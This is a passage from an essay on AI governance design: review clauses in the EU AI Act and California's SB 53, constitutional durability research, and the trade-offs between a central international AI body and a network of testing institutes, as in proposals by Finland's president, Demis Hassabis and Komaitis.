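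The Act also requires the Commission to check every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need to change. The Commission must evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that.

California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, leaves reviewers with less power. Its threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ calculations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. But only the legislature can change those definitions, and if it does nothing, they remain the same.

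A review clause guarantees a report, but not that anyone will act on it. When standards for the AI Act's high-risk duties were missing, the EU postponed those duties through ordinary legislation, three years before the first full evaluation was due. A scheduled review may be more useful for less pressing problems, such as a threshold that slowly goes out of date.

Constitutions provide some evidence that flexible rules last longer. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied 935 national constitutions since 1789 and estimated the life expectancy of a new one at about 19 years. Constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer, as did those that were more detailed or involved more of society in writing them. Easier amendment probably helps because people who can change the part they dislike have less need to replace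 the whole text. India's constitution, for example, has been in force since 1950 and has more than 100 amendments.

The amendment procedure may matter less than this suggests, since Ginsburg and Melton later found that a country's past habits of amendment predicted amendments better than the formal rule did. Countries whose parties can agree on amendments may also have less reason to replace their constitutions, whatever the procedure. Nor does a long life prove success, since a body can last for decades without doing anything useful.

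### One central body or several linked ones

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out the case for and against a single AI body in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), using the history of trade, environmental and security institutions. A central body could have more political weight, and poor countries could take part more easily if they didn't have to send delegates to a dozen forums. It would also stop states from taking each issue to whichever forum suited them best. But it might be slow to set up and slow to adapt, and if it failed, no other body would be ready to take over. It might also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership.

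They concluded that the result would depend on the design, and that locking in an inadequate structure could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expected fragmentation to continue for now, and recommended watching whether the separate bodies organised themselves or were inadequate.

Fragmentation has continued since 2020, as governments have created the network of AI institutes, the UN panel, WAICO and the Paris arrangement, among others. The closest to a universal forum is the UN's Global Dialogue, which first met in July 2026, for only two days. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, that session was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members. WAICO is some evidence against the worry that founding a body takes too long, because its first members signed about a year after China proposed it. They could move that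 fast partly because the United States and its main allies weren't involved.

The separate bodies have organised themselves fairly well on testing methods but much less well on access to models, as the interruption of British testing in September 2026 showed.

Later that month, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal that could lead to a central body. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to consider founding an institution that would write standards, make it possible to check compliance and call governments together once AI models pass capability thresholds. Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore were among the first signatories,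 but the United States and China were not.

The Call does not specify how the institution would vote or change its rules. Somebody would also have to set the capability thresholds, and a state that didn't want a meeting would have a reason to keep them high. An adjustment procedure like the Montreal Protocol's would suit these thresholds if no state hosting a leading developer could veto a change.

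Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a different central body in July. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), it would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew. The industry would pay for it, and it would answer to the US government. It would probably be easier to found than a UN institution, because most of the leading companies are American. But other governments would depend on American consent to change its rules, as Intelsat's members did in the 1960s.

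In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports the Call's demands for testing but doubts the case for a new central institution. He argues that too few institutions can test advanced models independently, so governments depend on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies. He would build up testing expertise in many countries and then connect it through common standards, accreditation and controlled access to models.

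Komaitis's model is the internet, where separate organisations write technical standards, allocate addresses and coordinate domain names. After a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, countries, companies and universities set up their own teams to respond to attacks. In 1990 they created a forum to exchange information, without putting one body in charge. He expects similar benefits for AI, because a researcher in Nairobi may notice problems with a local language or public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley misses.

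A network of this kind makes a bad founding rule less harmful. If one institute's list of tests is out of date, another can try a better one without winning a vote to change every member's rules, and members can compare the results.

However, the organisations in a network can still have rules that are hard to change. Komaitis praises ICANN and the IETF, but domain-name companies can block policies at ICANN, and commercial conflict slowed the IETF's work under rough consensus. The internet was also spread across many networks when its institutions developed, while a few companies control the most advanced AI. Komaitis acknowledges this concentration, which weakens the comparison most on access to models. An incident-response team could study an attack on its own network, but an AI institute can't test an unreleased model unless the developer lets it.

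A network could deal with part of this problem if its members made access to a model in one country conditional on access for the others. They would then need a common rule about what counts as sufficient access and a way to change that rule, so they would face the central body's problems on a smaller scale. Without such a rule, voluntary access continues, and developers and their home governments never face a renewal vote at which the other members could demand better terms.
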